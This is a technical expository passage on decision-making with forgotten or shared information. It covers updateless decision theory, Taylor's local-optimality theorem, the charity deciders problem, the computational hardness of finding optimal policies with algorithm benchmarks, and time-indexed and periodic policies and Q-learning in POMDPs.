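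Copies without numbers could label themselves if they could communicate. Each could draw ten random bits and send them to the other, and the copy with the smaller number could then choose A. The two numbers would match in only one run in 1,024 on average. The draws need to be random because identical deterministic copies would send identical messages, which could not distinguish them.

### Two good policies

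In Dai's game, the copy that hears "1" cannot work out its best choice without an expectation about the other copy, which faces the same difficulty. If it expects the other copy to choose B, A is worth $10 and B is worth nothing. If it expects the other copy to choose A, the values are reversed. If it thinks both are equally likely, each option is worth $5.

One perfect policy is to choose A on hearing "1" and B on hearing "2", and the other is the reverse. The rules favour neither. If the copy that hears "1" follows the first policy and the copy that hears "2" follows the second, both choose A and earn nothing, even though each has carried out its part of a perfect policy.

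Dai found this gap in his own proposal, updateless decision theory. An updateless agent judges its options by their expected payoff under its prior probabilities for the possible worlds, which it does not revise when it observes something. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally defines the original version, UDT1, and Dai's repaired version, UDT1.1.

A UDT1 agent receives an input X and considers each possible output Y. For each Y, it estimates how likely each complete course of events would be if its algorithm returned Y on X, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. Dai calls the source of these probabilities the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works. The supposition is about the algorithm, so it covers every copy that receives X. But supposing that the algorithm returns A on "1" does not determine what it returns on "2",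 and the payoff in this game depends on both outputs.

A builder could avoid this problem by choosing the right probabilities in advance. If the agent assumes on hearing "1" that the other copy will choose B, and on hearing "2" that the other will choose A, both copies choose correctly and both assumptions come true. However, the builder has then solved the game for them. The opposite pair of assumptions would work equally well, so a general method of forming such probabilities would need a reason to prefer one pair.

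Even if the copies have a way to break the tie, they can settle on the worse of two policies. Suppose "1 gives A, 2 gives B" still pays each copy $10, but the reverse policy pays each only $8. A copy that hears "1" and expects the other to choose A does better with B, which earns it $8 instead of nothing. The other copy can reason the same way, so both can follow the worse policy without either making a mistake about its own act.

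Choosing each act separately is enough when the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on the choice for only one input. For instance, if the copy that hears "1" earned $10 for choosing A whatever the other copy did, it could ignore the other copy. In Dai's game, the formula multiplies the two choices together, so the value of each depends on the other.

### Choosing the whole policy

A UDT1.1 agent chooses its policy before it uses its input. As McAllister defines the procedure, the agent considers every mapping from inputs to outputs, calculates the expected utility of implementing each one, and selects the best. Only then does it look at its input, and it returns the output that the chosen mapping assigns. In Dai's game there are four deterministic mappings:

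| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy earns |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two rows tie for best, so the agent needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Both copies make the same calculation and use the same rule, so both select "A on 1, B on 2". They use their numbers only after selecting a row. If the tie-breaking rule depended on the number, the copies could select different rows and both choose the same letter.

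Dai had described a similar problem years earlier in *SSA and game theory* (2002). Two copies of a person must each pick option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If the first copy picks option 1, the person wins a good television, and otherwise a worse one. If the second copy picks option 1, the person wins a stereo, and otherwise a good television. The person would most like one good television and a stereo, which requires both copies to pick option 1. A copy that expects the other to pick option 1 has no reason to switch, because the person would then get either the worse television and a stereo or two good televisions. But depending on how much the person values each combination, it can also be stable for both copies to pick option 2. Dai's answer was that the copies could coordinate on the better outcome, either in advance or implicitly. UDT1.1 gives them a procedure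 for doing so implicitly.

Ordinary game theory supports part of this. According to the LessWrong post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, when all players value outcomes the same way, a joint policy with the highest possible expected payoff is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by departing from it alone. So a player can follow the best policy without knowing that the others use updateless decision theory. But as a commenter objected, she still has to expect them to follow that policy. If they have settled on a worse equilibrium, she may lose by departing from it alone. The post's author agreed that she is "justified in assuming" the others will cooperate, which is a weaker claim than saying she doesn't need to assume it.

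The same discussion raised the question of whether UDT1.1 is needed for choosing between equilibria or for something else. In the post author's example, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob which of two buttons to press, and their instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so the players don't need to choose between equilibria. Yet a UDT1 agent that acts only on what it can prove gets stuck. It can suppose only that every copy that hears the same instruction obeys, but the payoff also depends on a player who may have heard the other instruction.

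A commenter replied that an agent using probabilities would have no trouble here. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so the agent would refuse only if it thought that obeying made the other player less likely to obey. This seems right, but it does not help in Dai's game, where the better option depends on what the other copy does. There the agent has to consider its outputs on both inputs together and settle on the same good policy as its copy.

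The argument from shared interests does not extend to players with different interests. In the same 2002 message, Dai describes two prisoners with amnesia who do not know whether they are player A or player B. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves five. If only one defects, the defector serves three months and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who expects the other to cooperate serves less time by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Dai rejects the idea that each prisoner should think of herself as both players, because it would imply that she should cooperate. Yet if the two have the same agent state and use a deterministic policy, they must act alike, and both serve less time if that policy is to cooperate. Causal and evidential theory again disagree about whether this gives a prisoner a reason to cooperate.

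### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor's post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* shows how well an agent can do by choosing one act at a time in a wide class of problems. A memoryless Cartesian environment has a set of states, one of which is the starting state. In each state the agent receives an observation, which depends only on the state, and takes an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The run ends when it reaches a terminal state, and each terminal state has a payoff. Taylor assumes that the expected number of steps is finite.

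The agent remembers nothing, so its agent state is its current observation. Its policy assigns a probability to each action given each observation. "Cartesian" refers to the assumption of a sharp boundary between agent and environment.

Dai's game fits this definition if we model the two copies, which act once each, as one agent that acts twice. The agent starts in a state where it observes "1". Its first action, A or B, leads to one of two states that record which it chose, and it observes "2" in both. Its second action ends the run. The order of the choices makes no difference because the agent, unlike the environment, has no record of its first action. Newcomb's problem also fits if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent.

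Taylor's test for a policy uses two quantities:

- F(s) is the expected number of times that a run visits state s under the policy.
- Q(s,a) is the expected payoff if the agent takes action a in state s this once and follows the policy afterwards.

A policy is locally optimal if, for every observation o, every action that it sometimes takes on o has the highest possible value of

the sum of F(s)Q(s,a) over all states s in which the agent observes o.

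Dividing each F(s) by the total of F for that observation gives frequency-weighted beliefs about which state the agent is in, so a causal thirder asks the same question. Taylor calls these beliefs SIA probabilities, after the self-indication assumption. Taylor skips the division so that the condition also makes sense for an observation that never occurs.

By the theorem, every ex ante best policy is locally optimal. To prove this, suppose that a policy is not locally optimal. Then on some observation o it sometimes takes an action b, although another action a has a higher weighted value. Now move a small probability ε from b to a whenever the agent observes o.

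On each visit to a state s with that observation, the agent now takes a instead of b with extra probability ε. If it follows the old policy afterwards, this changes its expected payoff by ε[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)]. The run visits s an expected F(s) times, so the change in the policy's ex ante value is

ε × (the sum of F(s)[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)] over the states where it observes o),

plus a correction for runs in which the agent switches from b to a more than once. Two switches have a probability of order ε^2, so for small enough ε the correction is too small to matter. The sum is positive because a has the higher weighted value. The changed policy is therefore better, and the original was not the best.

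For the driver, the sum is 4 - 6p, the expression that both she and the planner set to zero. Piccione and Rubinstein's result about the multiselves test is the same theorem for decision trees. Taylor's version applies to environments with states and transitions, the form commonly used in control theory and machine learning.

### Why passing the test is not enough

In Dai's game, one possible policy is to choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin, whichever number the agent observes. A and B are then each worth $5 on average, because the other copy also chooses at random. Every action the policy takes is as good as any alternative, so the policy is locally optimal. But it ignores the numbers and earns only $5 per copy.

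If x = 1/2 + a and y = 1/2 + b, the average payoff is 5 - 20ab dollars. When only one of the two probabilities changes from 1/2, either a or b is zero and the payoff stays at $5. When one rises and the other falls, the payoff increases. The test misses this improvement because it covers only one observation at a time, and the improvement requires changes on both.

The coin and the two perfect policies all pass the test in this game. The reverse policy also passes in the version where it pays $8, and small changes to both probabilities together only make it worse. An agent would have to change both choices completely to reach the $10 policy. Taylor compares the situation to a cooperative game in which some Nash equilibria are worse than others.

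Switching to another decision theory does not remove the problem. In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld shows that every ex ante best policy also passes a corresponding test for evidential theory with halfer beliefs. As in the driver's case, such an agent counts each run once, so it picks the action on the current observation that has the highest ex ante value, holding the rest of its policy fixed.

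Another commenter said that dividing a run's probability between its occasions and then adding it up again achieves nothing. Oesterheld agreed that this makes no mathematical difference and only puts the calculation in the form of evidential theory, in which agents usually have beliefs about where they are. He also agreed that the test does not coordinate choices across different observations, and thought doing so would need the ex ante perspective.

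In Dai's game each number occurs exactly once per run, so halfers and thirders have the same beliefs. Causal and evidential agents also agree if they treat their choice for one number as no evidence about their choice for the other, so all of them can end up tossing coins. An evidential agent that does take its choice as evidence about the other copy's, despite the different numbers, does no better, because choosing A then suggests that the other copy chooses A too, and likewise for B, which makes tossing a coin look best.

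### Ten people who share a decision

After making an observation, an agent can also judge a locally optimal policy to be better than the policy that was best ex ante. A problem posed by the LessWrong user psy-kosh shows how this can happen without copies or forgetting.

Ten people want to raise as much as possible for a charity. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. The organiser then picks deciders at random, one if the coin lands heads and nine if it lands tails. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but nothing about the others. Every decider must accept or refuse an offer.

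| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders accept | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders refuse | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten plan to accept, the charity can expect (100 + 1,000)/2 = $550. If they plan to refuse, it gets $700, so refusing is the better policy.

Suppose someone learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was 1/10 on heads and 9/10 on tails, so by ordinary conditional probability she is 90% sure of tails. Accepting then seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, compared with $700 for refusing. Every decider can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity's average falls to $550.

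One explanation for the discrepancy is that the $910 counts some donations several times. Twenty typical games, ten with heads and ten with tails, have 10 + 90 = 100 deciders. If everyone accepts, the charity gets 10 × $100 + 10 × $1,000 = $11,000, or $550 per game. But if every decider writes down the donation in her own game, the figures add up to $91,000, or $910 per decider, because each $1,000 donation is written down nine times.

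We can correct this by crediting each decider with an equal share of the donation. Accepting is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 to a decider, and refusing is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. Refusing is better by the same ratio as in the plan. The sharing rule gives the right answer, but it needs a justification, because the people in the problem care about the whole donation, not their share of the credit.

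A causal theorist instead objects that the decider controls only her own answer. If she expects the others to refuse, refusing is worth $700 and accepting is worth only $10, because on tails the deciders would disagree. If she expects them to accept, accepting is worth $910 and refusing is worth $70. So someone who expects the others to keep to the plan should keep to it too. But "everyone accepts" is also an equilibrium, as in the version of Dai's game with payoffs of $10 and $8, so the argument does not determine which policy a group should adopt.

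An updateless agent attributes the discrepancy to leaving out the cases in which she is not a decider. She has an even chance of not being a decider, and she would then be 90% sure of heads. Other people carry out the policy in those cases, and accepting is worth only 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = $190. Averaging this with the $910 from the cases in which she is a decider gives the original $550. Refusing is worth $700 in both kinds of case.

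Her belief that the coin probably landed tails is not the mistake. Suppose an outsider picks one room in advance, checks whether the person in it is a decider, and then accepts or refuses for everybody. The outsider should accept on finding a decider and refuse otherwise, which raises an average of (910 + 700)/2 = $805. Here the answer can depend on whether one particular person is a decider. But if someone who knows where the deciders are always shows the outsider a decider's room, the outsider learns nothing about the coin and should refuse. The original game resembles the second case, because the people who give the answer are always deciders.

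One could object that a decider has no reason to care about cases she now knows are not actual, so refusing was right before she learned her status and accepting is right afterwards. A commenter on Taylor's post replies that, besides having a higher average payoff, the ex ante best policy gives an agent who follows it no motive to modify itself or hide future evidence from itself. In psy-kosh's problem, ten people who foresaw that they would all accept would give up as much as $150 of the donation to bind themselves to refuse. Ten updateless people would gain nothing by binding themselves, since they would refuse anyway.

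The argument is strongest for people choosing how they, or agents they are building, will reason in future. It is less persuasive to someone who is already in the room and insists that only the actual coin toss matters. But if she assumes that her answer determines everyone's when she calculates the $910, she must also consider what the same policy does when others have to answer.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

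Under UDT1.1, an agent compares all its policies. With two inputs and two options, the deterministic policies fit in a four-row table, but their number doubles with every further input. If randomising can help, the agent also has to compare infinitely many combinations of probabilities.

Finding the best policy means maximising a polynomial. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the actions and chance events along it. The ex ante value is the sum, over all runs, of each run's probability times its payoff, which is a polynomial in the policy's action probabilities. An action's probability is squared if a run takes that action twice at the same information set, and cubed if it does so three times. For example, if a motorway has three exits that look alike, and leaving at the third is worth 10, passing them all is worth 1 and leaving earlier is worth 0, then the value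 of continuing with probability p at each exit is p^3 + 10p^2(1-p). This is highest at p = 20/27, where it is about 1.83.

The conversion also works in the other direction, from a polynomial to a decision problem. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with 2x^2y - 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. Each variable has its own information set, where the agent can go left or right, and x, y and z are the probabilities of going left. Chance selects one of the two terms with equal probability. If it selects the first, the agent meets the x set twice and the y set once, and the payoff is 4 if it goes left every time. If chance selects the second, the agent meets each set once, and the payoff is -6 if it goes left every time. In all other cases the payoff is 0. The expected payoff is therefore (1/2)(4x^2y) - (1/2)(6xyz) = 2x^2y - 3xyz. A similar construction works for any polynomial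 over such a range, so a general method for finding best policies would also be a general method for maximising these polynomials.

Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard, which means that a fast method that solves every case would also give fast methods for all problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Approximating the best policy is also hard. 1992 work by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo, together with later results, shows that for any fixed margin below 1/8, it is NP-complete to decide whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short of it by that margin.

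The best policy is easier to find with some kinds of forgetting than with others. Isbell showed that an agent without absentmindedness never needs to randomise, which allows other search methods. With A-loss recall, where everything the player has forgotten can be traced to forgetting her own earlier actions, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. Dai's game belongs to this class if we treat the two copies as one player.

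Since the best policy can be too hard to find, researchers often look for one that passes Taylor's test. Tewolde and colleagues call such a policy a CDT equilibrium, because an agent using causal decision theory has no reason to depart from it on a single occasion. The partial derivatives of the polynomial give the expected gain from a one-time departure, weighted by how often the agent reaches each decision point. A CDT equilibrium is therefore a first-order optimum, meaning no small change to the policy raises its value in proportion to the size of the change. A computer can calculate all the derivatives with one pass down the decision tree and one pass back up.

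Gradient methods use these derivatives to improve a policy in small steps. In Dai's game, they find one of the perfect policies from almost any starting point. But if x and y start equal, their derivatives are equal too, so the steps never separate them and the policy approaches the fair coin. Two copies that begin with the same probabilities and learn in exactly the same way would never use their numbers. Starting from random probabilities avoids this, but does not guarantee finding the best of several local optima.

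### Testing the algorithms on 61 problems

Tewolde and colleagues compared algorithms on 61 problems from three families: simulation, subgroup detection and random problems. The detection problems resemble the game Battleship, played by someone who remembers hits but forgets misses. The random problems have random decision trees with payoffs between 0 and 1. The largest trees have many millions of nodes (decision points and outcomes).

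Of the eight methods, only Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, guarantees the best policy when it finishes, to within a small tolerance. The other seven search for first-order optima. Despite its name, projected gradient descent here moves the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff, then adjusts them to be valid probabilities again. Optimistic gradient descent also uses the previous gradient as a prediction of the next. AMSGrad adapts its step size to earlier gradients.

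The remaining four methods are versions of regret matching, which researchers had used mainly for two-player zero-sum games. For each action at an information set, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It sets the action's probability in proportion to this total, counting negative totals as zero. RM+ also resets negative totals to zero after every round, so the probability of an action that did badly in earlier rounds can rise again quickly. The predictive versions, PRM and PRM+, also use a prediction of the next gradient.

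Tewolde and colleagues ran the seven first-order methods from 12 random starting policies on each problem and reported the median result. They stopped a run when it came within one millionth of satisfying the first-order condition, completed 6,000 rounds, or reached a time limit, usually four hours. The table gives the percentage of the 61 problems on which each method matched the best value any method found, and the percentage on which it converged before reaching a limit.

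| Method | Best value found | Converged |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Regret matching (RM) | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| RM+ | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| PRM | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| PRM+ | 70.5% | 80.3% |

Gurobi finished only on the smaller problems, with up to about 100,000 nodes in the simulation family and 20,000 in the others. On a simulation problem with about 7,000 nodes, it took 96 seconds to find a policy worth 8.58, while the first-order methods found one of equal value in about 0.05 seconds. On another with 540,000 nodes, the best policy Gurobi had found by the time limit was worth 6.41. All the first-order methods with reported results reached 8.54 in just over three minutes or less, and regret matching took 19 seconds.

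The regret-matching methods found the best values most often, even though they have no step size to tune and Tewolde and colleagues reported the best of four step sizes for each kind of gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad. On a random problem with 23 million nodes, RM and RM+ took about 23 minutes, while gradient descent took 3 hours and 37 minutes. But AMSGrad took only 13 minutes, and it converged on more problems than any other method. So the advantage of regret matching over a well-tuned alternative is more in the policies it finds than in its speed.

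The first-order methods matched Gurobi's value on every individually listed problem that Gurobi finished, so they had found the best policy. These were the easier problems. On three random problems with 24,000 to 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found policies worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69, while the best median results from the first-order methods were 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which all their gradient and regret-matching methods converge to a first-order optimum that can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best policy.

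## A track whose cells look alike: policies indexed by time

A clock, like the numbers in Dai's game, can be worth a lot even to an agent with a working sensor. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give an example with an endless track of cells numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a system whose next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action, and which the agent sees only in part.)

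The agent starts in cell 1. Its sensor shows only the colour of the current cell, say white for odd-numbered cells and grey for even-numbered ones. At each step the agent takes action 0 or action 1. The right action for the cell gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell forward. The wrong action gives a reward of −1 and returns the agent to cell 1. Action 0 is right in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and every later cell of the form n(n+1)/2 + 1, so the gaps between these cells keep growing. Action 1 is right in all the others.

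| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | white | grey | white | grey | white | grey | white | grey | white | grey | white |
| Right action | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reward that comes k steps after the first is multiplied by γ^k, where γ = 0.9 is the discount factor, so later rewards count for less. An agent that is right at every step therefore gets 1 + γ + γ^2 + ... = 1/(1-γ) = 10, the highest possible value.

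An agent that sees only the colour and has no clock must use a stationary policy, and only four of these are deterministic:

- Two of them take action 1 on white. This is wrong in cell 1, so the agent never leaves it and gets -10.
- Action 0 on white and action 1 on grey is right in cell 1 and wrong in cell 2. The rewards alternate between 1 and -1, which is worth 1/(1+γ), or about 0.53.
- Action 0 on both colours is right in cells 1 and 2 and wrong in cell 3. The rewards repeat as 1, 1, -1, which is worth (1+γ-γ^2)/(1-γ^3), or about 4.02.

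Choosing actions at random hardly helps. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, simulated random stationary policies, varying each probability in steps of 0.01, and found a negligible difference from 4.02. The best deterministic policy visits two white cells, 1 and 3, and these show why small changes fail. Taking action 1 on a single visit would gain 1.40 in cell 3 and lose 1.40 in cell 1. The agent reaches cell 3 two steps after cell 1, so the gain counts for only 0.81 times as much as the loss.

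### What the clock supplies

If the agent has a clock, its policy can be a list (π1, π2, π3, ...), where the time-indexed sub-policy πt gives an action for each colour at time t. An agent that has made no mistakes is in cell t at time t, so πt should take action 0 if t is 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and action 1 otherwise, whatever the colour. This policy takes the right action at every step and is worth 10.

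The sensor distinguishes odd cells from even ones, but cells 1 and 3 are both white and need different actions. The clock distinguishes all the cells without measuring anything about the track, but only because the agent knows where it started and how each action moves it. An agent that remembered all its past actions could work out its position in the same way, and would also get 10.

The fixed list is fragile, however. If the agent slips once, at time 8, and goes back to cell 1, it never gets past cell 2 again. Getting past cell 2 requires taking action 0 twice in a row, and the list has two consecutive 0s only at times 1 and 2. A better list would use the colour as a check, because an agent that sees white at an even time can tell that it is out of step.

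### When a clock adds nothing

Sinha and Mahajan leave the clock out of what they call the agent state and let the policy depend on time separately. Let z stand for this remainder, meaning everything the agent can use except the clock. On the track, z is the colour. They call it an information state if it meets two conditions:

1. Given z and the action, the rest of the agent's history makes no difference to the expected reward.
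2. Given z and the action, the rest of the history makes no difference to the probabilities of the next z.

The colour fails the first condition, since action 0 on white gives a reward of 1 in cell 1 and −1 in cell 3, and the history determines which cell the agent is in. The cell number would meet both conditions. So does the belief state, which gives the probability of each state of the world given everything the agent has seen and done. Maintaining a belief state requires a full model of the system and often a lot of computation, so engineers use simpler summaries, such as the last few observations.

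If z is an information state, the best value from z onwards satisfies

V(z) = max over a of [r(z,a) + γ × (the sum of P(z'|z,a)V(z') over all z')],

where r is the expected reward and P gives the probabilities of the next z. Nothing in this equation depends on the time, so the action that is best for z is best whenever z occurs. One deterministic stationary policy then does as well as any policy that uses the whole history, and neither a clock nor a coin can improve on it.

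Otherwise the kinds of policy can differ in value. On the track, the best of each kind compare as follows:

| Policy | Deterministic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 4.02 | about 4.02 |
| Time-varying | 10 | 10 |

Every stationary policy is a time-varying one that happens not to change, and every deterministic policy is a random one with probabilities of 0 and 1. So moving down or to the right in such a table can never lower the best value. Sinha and Mahajan prove that the two entries in the bottom row are always equal, so an agent that knows the time can't raise its best value by choosing actions at random.

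### A coin or a clock

An agent that cannot tell the time may do better if it randomizes its actions. In Sinha and Mahajan's second example, the world has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and starts in state 0. Action 1 gives a reward of -0.5 in every state. Action 0 gives -1 in state 0, 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The actions also affect which state comes next. The agent observes nothing, so z never changes, and the only deterministic stationary policies are always taking action 0 and always taking action 1. Always taking action 1 has a value of -5 at γ = 0.9. Taking action 1 with a probability of about 0.39 at each step does better than either deterministic policy.

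Sinha and Mahajan credit earlier work with discovering that randomizing actions and letting the policy depend on time can each help. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses a simpler system with two states that look the same. Action A is right in one state and B in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the system to the other state, while the wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the system where it is.

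An agent that always takes the same action is right at most once, then stays stuck in the state where that action is wrong. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this policy is worth at best 1 - 9 = -8. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step is right half the time, and its policy is worth 0. Alternating between A and B is worth at least -1 + 9 = 8, because even if the first action is wrong, the system stays in the same state and every later action is right. An agent that could see the state would get 10. These gaps grow in proportion to R, so there is no limit to how much an agent can lose by confusing two states.

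The alternating agent loses only a single step if it makes one mistake at the start, but one slip on the coloured track ruins the rest of the list. How well a clock works without a sensor therefore depends on whether the system gets back in sync with the clock after an error.

### Choosing the rules before the run starts

Anyone who knows the track's layout can write down the best list. In general, finding the best list is harder, because the usual method of dynamic programming does not apply. That method values what the agent knows at each time as the reward it expects now plus the value of what it will know next. The online chapter *Designer's Approach* explains that this step is valid only if the agent's information at time t+1 includes everything it had at time t. An agent that sees only the present colour does not meet this condition, because it no longer has the previous colour.

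The designer's approach avoids this by taking the point of view of whoever builds the agent. The designer knows how the system works but sees nothing of the run, so she never forgets an observation. She can do the following before the run starts:

1. Write down ξ1, the probability of each combination of world state and z at time 1.
2. For any distribution ξ and any rule π for a single step, calculate the expected reward r(ξ,π) and the distribution φ(ξ,π) for the next step.
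3. Solve V(ξ) = max over π of [r(ξ,π) + γV(φ(ξ,π))]. This gives a best rule ψ(ξ) for every distribution.
4. Work forwards. Set π1 = ψ(ξ1) and ξ2 = φ(ξ1,π1), then π2 = ψ(ξ2), and so on, and give the agent the resulting list.

The two-state system is small enough to solve by hand. Let q be the designer's probability that B is the right action, and let the rule be to take A with probability p. With R = 1, the expected reward is (2p-1)(1-2q). Action A always leaves the system in the state where B is right, either by moving it there or by failing to move it away. Action B does the reverse. So the next value of q is simply p, and the equation becomes

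V(q) = max over p of [(2p-1)(1-2q) + γV(p)].

For γ = 0.9, the solution is V(q) = 9 + |1-2q|. The best rule is to choose A when q is below 1/2 and B when it is above, and the two are equally good at 1/2. Suppose the designer doesn't know the state at the start, so q = 1/2. Her first action earns 0 on average whichever she chooses, but if it is A, she knows that B is right next, then A, then B, and so on. Her list of actions is worth 9, even though neither she nor the agent ever observes anything. If the agent instead flipped a fair coin at each step, q would stay at 1/2 and the average reward would be 0 at every step.

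The designer's rule ψ, which Sinha and Mahajan call a meta-policy, can be the same at every step of an infinite run, because the future looks the same from a given ξ whenever it occurs. But the agent does not know ξ, so it cannot apply ψ. It can follow only the rules that ψ produces, and these change as ξ changes. In the two-state system, q alternates between 1 and 0, so the list of rules alternates too. On the track, ξ moves to a new cell at every step and never returns, so the list never settles into a repeating pattern.

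The solution also shows why the designer doesn't need coins. V is lowest at q = 1/2 and rises in a straight line on each side, since knowing more about the state is never worse for her. In general, V is convex, meaning its graph never lies above a straight line joining two of its points. Because r and φ are linear in π's probabilities, the quantity the designer maximises is convex too, so it reaches its maximum at a rule whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. For runs of limited length, the same conclusion follows from Isbell's result about absentmindedness, because an agent with a clock never meets the same information set twice.

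Control theorists classify this as a decentralised problem, even though there is only one agent. The agent at time 5 and the agent at time 6 have the same goal but different information, like two members of a team who cannot talk to each other. This is close to how Isbell interpreted such games. Hans Witsenhausen first proposed the general method, which later researchers adapted to agents with finite memory and then rediscovered under another name. The method also works for real teams. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all the agents know can choose a prescription for each agent, which is a function from that agent's private information to an action. The coordinator cannot choose the actions directly because they have to depend on private information. The designer's ξ then becomes a distribution over the state of the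 world and every agent's memory, so the method is practical only when the agents have little private information.

Randomising can become useful again when there are many agents. Bayraktar and Kara (2026), in *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*, study a large population of agents that observe the same hidden state through identical channels. In the limit of infinitely many agents, they also treat the problem as a deterministic choice of policies, but show that the best policy has to randomise over actions. This fits with the single-agent case, where an agent can do without randomising because a clock gives it a different state at each time, but a clock cannot separate agents that act at the same time.

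### Clocks that start again

An agent cannot store an endless list of unrelated rules. A periodic policy is a compromise that cycles through m rules, so the agent needs only a clock that counts from 0 to m-1 and then returns to 0. This clock takes about log2(m) bits, which is one bit for m = 2 and three for m = 8.

Sinha and colleagues searched all the deterministic periodic policies for the track with periods up to 10. These are the best values:

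| Odd period | Best value | Even period | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.02 | 2 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 7.48 | 4 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.81 | 6 | 7.48 |
| 7 | 9.34 | 8 | 8.49 |
| 9 | 9.61 | 10 | 8.81 |

A longer period is guaranteed to do at least as well as a shorter one only if it is a multiple of the shorter one. A policy of period 3 is also a policy of period 6, so the best policy of period 6 can't do worse than the best policy of period 3. But a policy of period 3 is usually not a policy of period 4, so the best policy of period 4 can do worse.

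The odd periods do well because the colour alternates as long as the agent moves forward, and so acts as a second clock with period 2. With the colour and a clock of period 3, the agent can distinguish six successive steps. A clock of period 2 adds no information beyond the colour, and a clock of period 6 already implies the colour, so it does no better than one of period 3.

A policy worth 7.48 at period 3 takes the right action in cells 1 to 5 and deliberately takes the wrong one in cell 6, which returns the agent to cell 1 just as the clock restarts. If the agent also took the right action in cells 6 and 7, it would fail in cell 8 and be back in cell 1 at time 9, when the clock shows the same reading as at time 3. At time 3 the agent sees white and needs action 1, so it would take action 1 in cell 1 too and lose another step. That policy is worth only 7.03. The values for periods 5, 7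 and 9 fit the same pattern, with 9, 13 and 17 right actions before each deliberate mistake.

No periodic policy reaches 10, because the correct sequence of actions never repeats. With a long enough period, though, the agent can get as close to 10 as we like.

### Learning a periodic policy

The designer's method needs a complete model of the system and, even with one, is intractable for all but toy problems, as Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) note in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*. An agent without a model can instead learn from experience. In Q-learning, it keeps a table of estimates of the discounted future reward for each z and action. After each step, it moves the entry for the previous z and the action taken towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest entry for the new z. The learned policy takes the action with the highest entry for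 the current z, so it is deterministic and stationary.

A 2024 article by Sinha and colleagues gives the agent m tables, one for each reading of a clock with period m. The agent updates the table for the current reading using the table for the next reading. Sinha and colleagues prove that the tables converge if the agent explores with a fixed periodic policy that keeps trying every action and the system settles into a repeating pattern. But the limit depends on how the agent explores, because the exploration policy affects how often each hidden state occurs with a given z, and the table averages over those states. Singh and colleagues had already found this dependence for ordinary Q-learning with hidden states.

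Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a system with six states, two observations and two actions. They found by exhaustive search that the best deterministic stationary policy has a value of 2.633 and the best with period 2 has a value of 6.793. They tried three exploration policies for each kind of learner, with 25 runs each. The periodic learner found the best policy with one of them, but with the other two it learned policies with values of only 1.064 and 0.532. The stationary learner's results were 0, 1.064 and 2.633.

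Both learners got 1.064 when they explored by tossing a fair coin at every step. With this exploration, each hidden state is equally likely at both clock readings in the long run, so the periodic learner's two tables converge to the same values and it learns a stationary policy. To learn a policy that depends on time, the agent has to explore in a way that depends on time. A clock therefore makes a better policy available, but the agent may not find it, and Sinha and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out what makes a good periodic exploration policy. Longer periods make the search harder because they require more tables and the agent updates each table only once every m steps.

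The 2025 article adds regularisation, which most practical learning algorithms use in some form, typically as a bonus for keeping the policy random. The learned policies are then usually random, which can help an agent without a clock. Both the stationary and the periodic versions still converge, and in a test with four states their tables approached the predicted limits. But the limits again depend on exploration, and the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be the best one.

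### Whether a clock counts as memory

Singh and colleagues excluded time-varying policies from their search because following one requires a memory of the time elapsed. They argued that an agent with memory could use it to estimate the hidden state instead, and that it was not clear whether a time-varying policy would still have any advantage. Sinha and colleagues answer that varying a policy over time is fundamentally different from adding memory.

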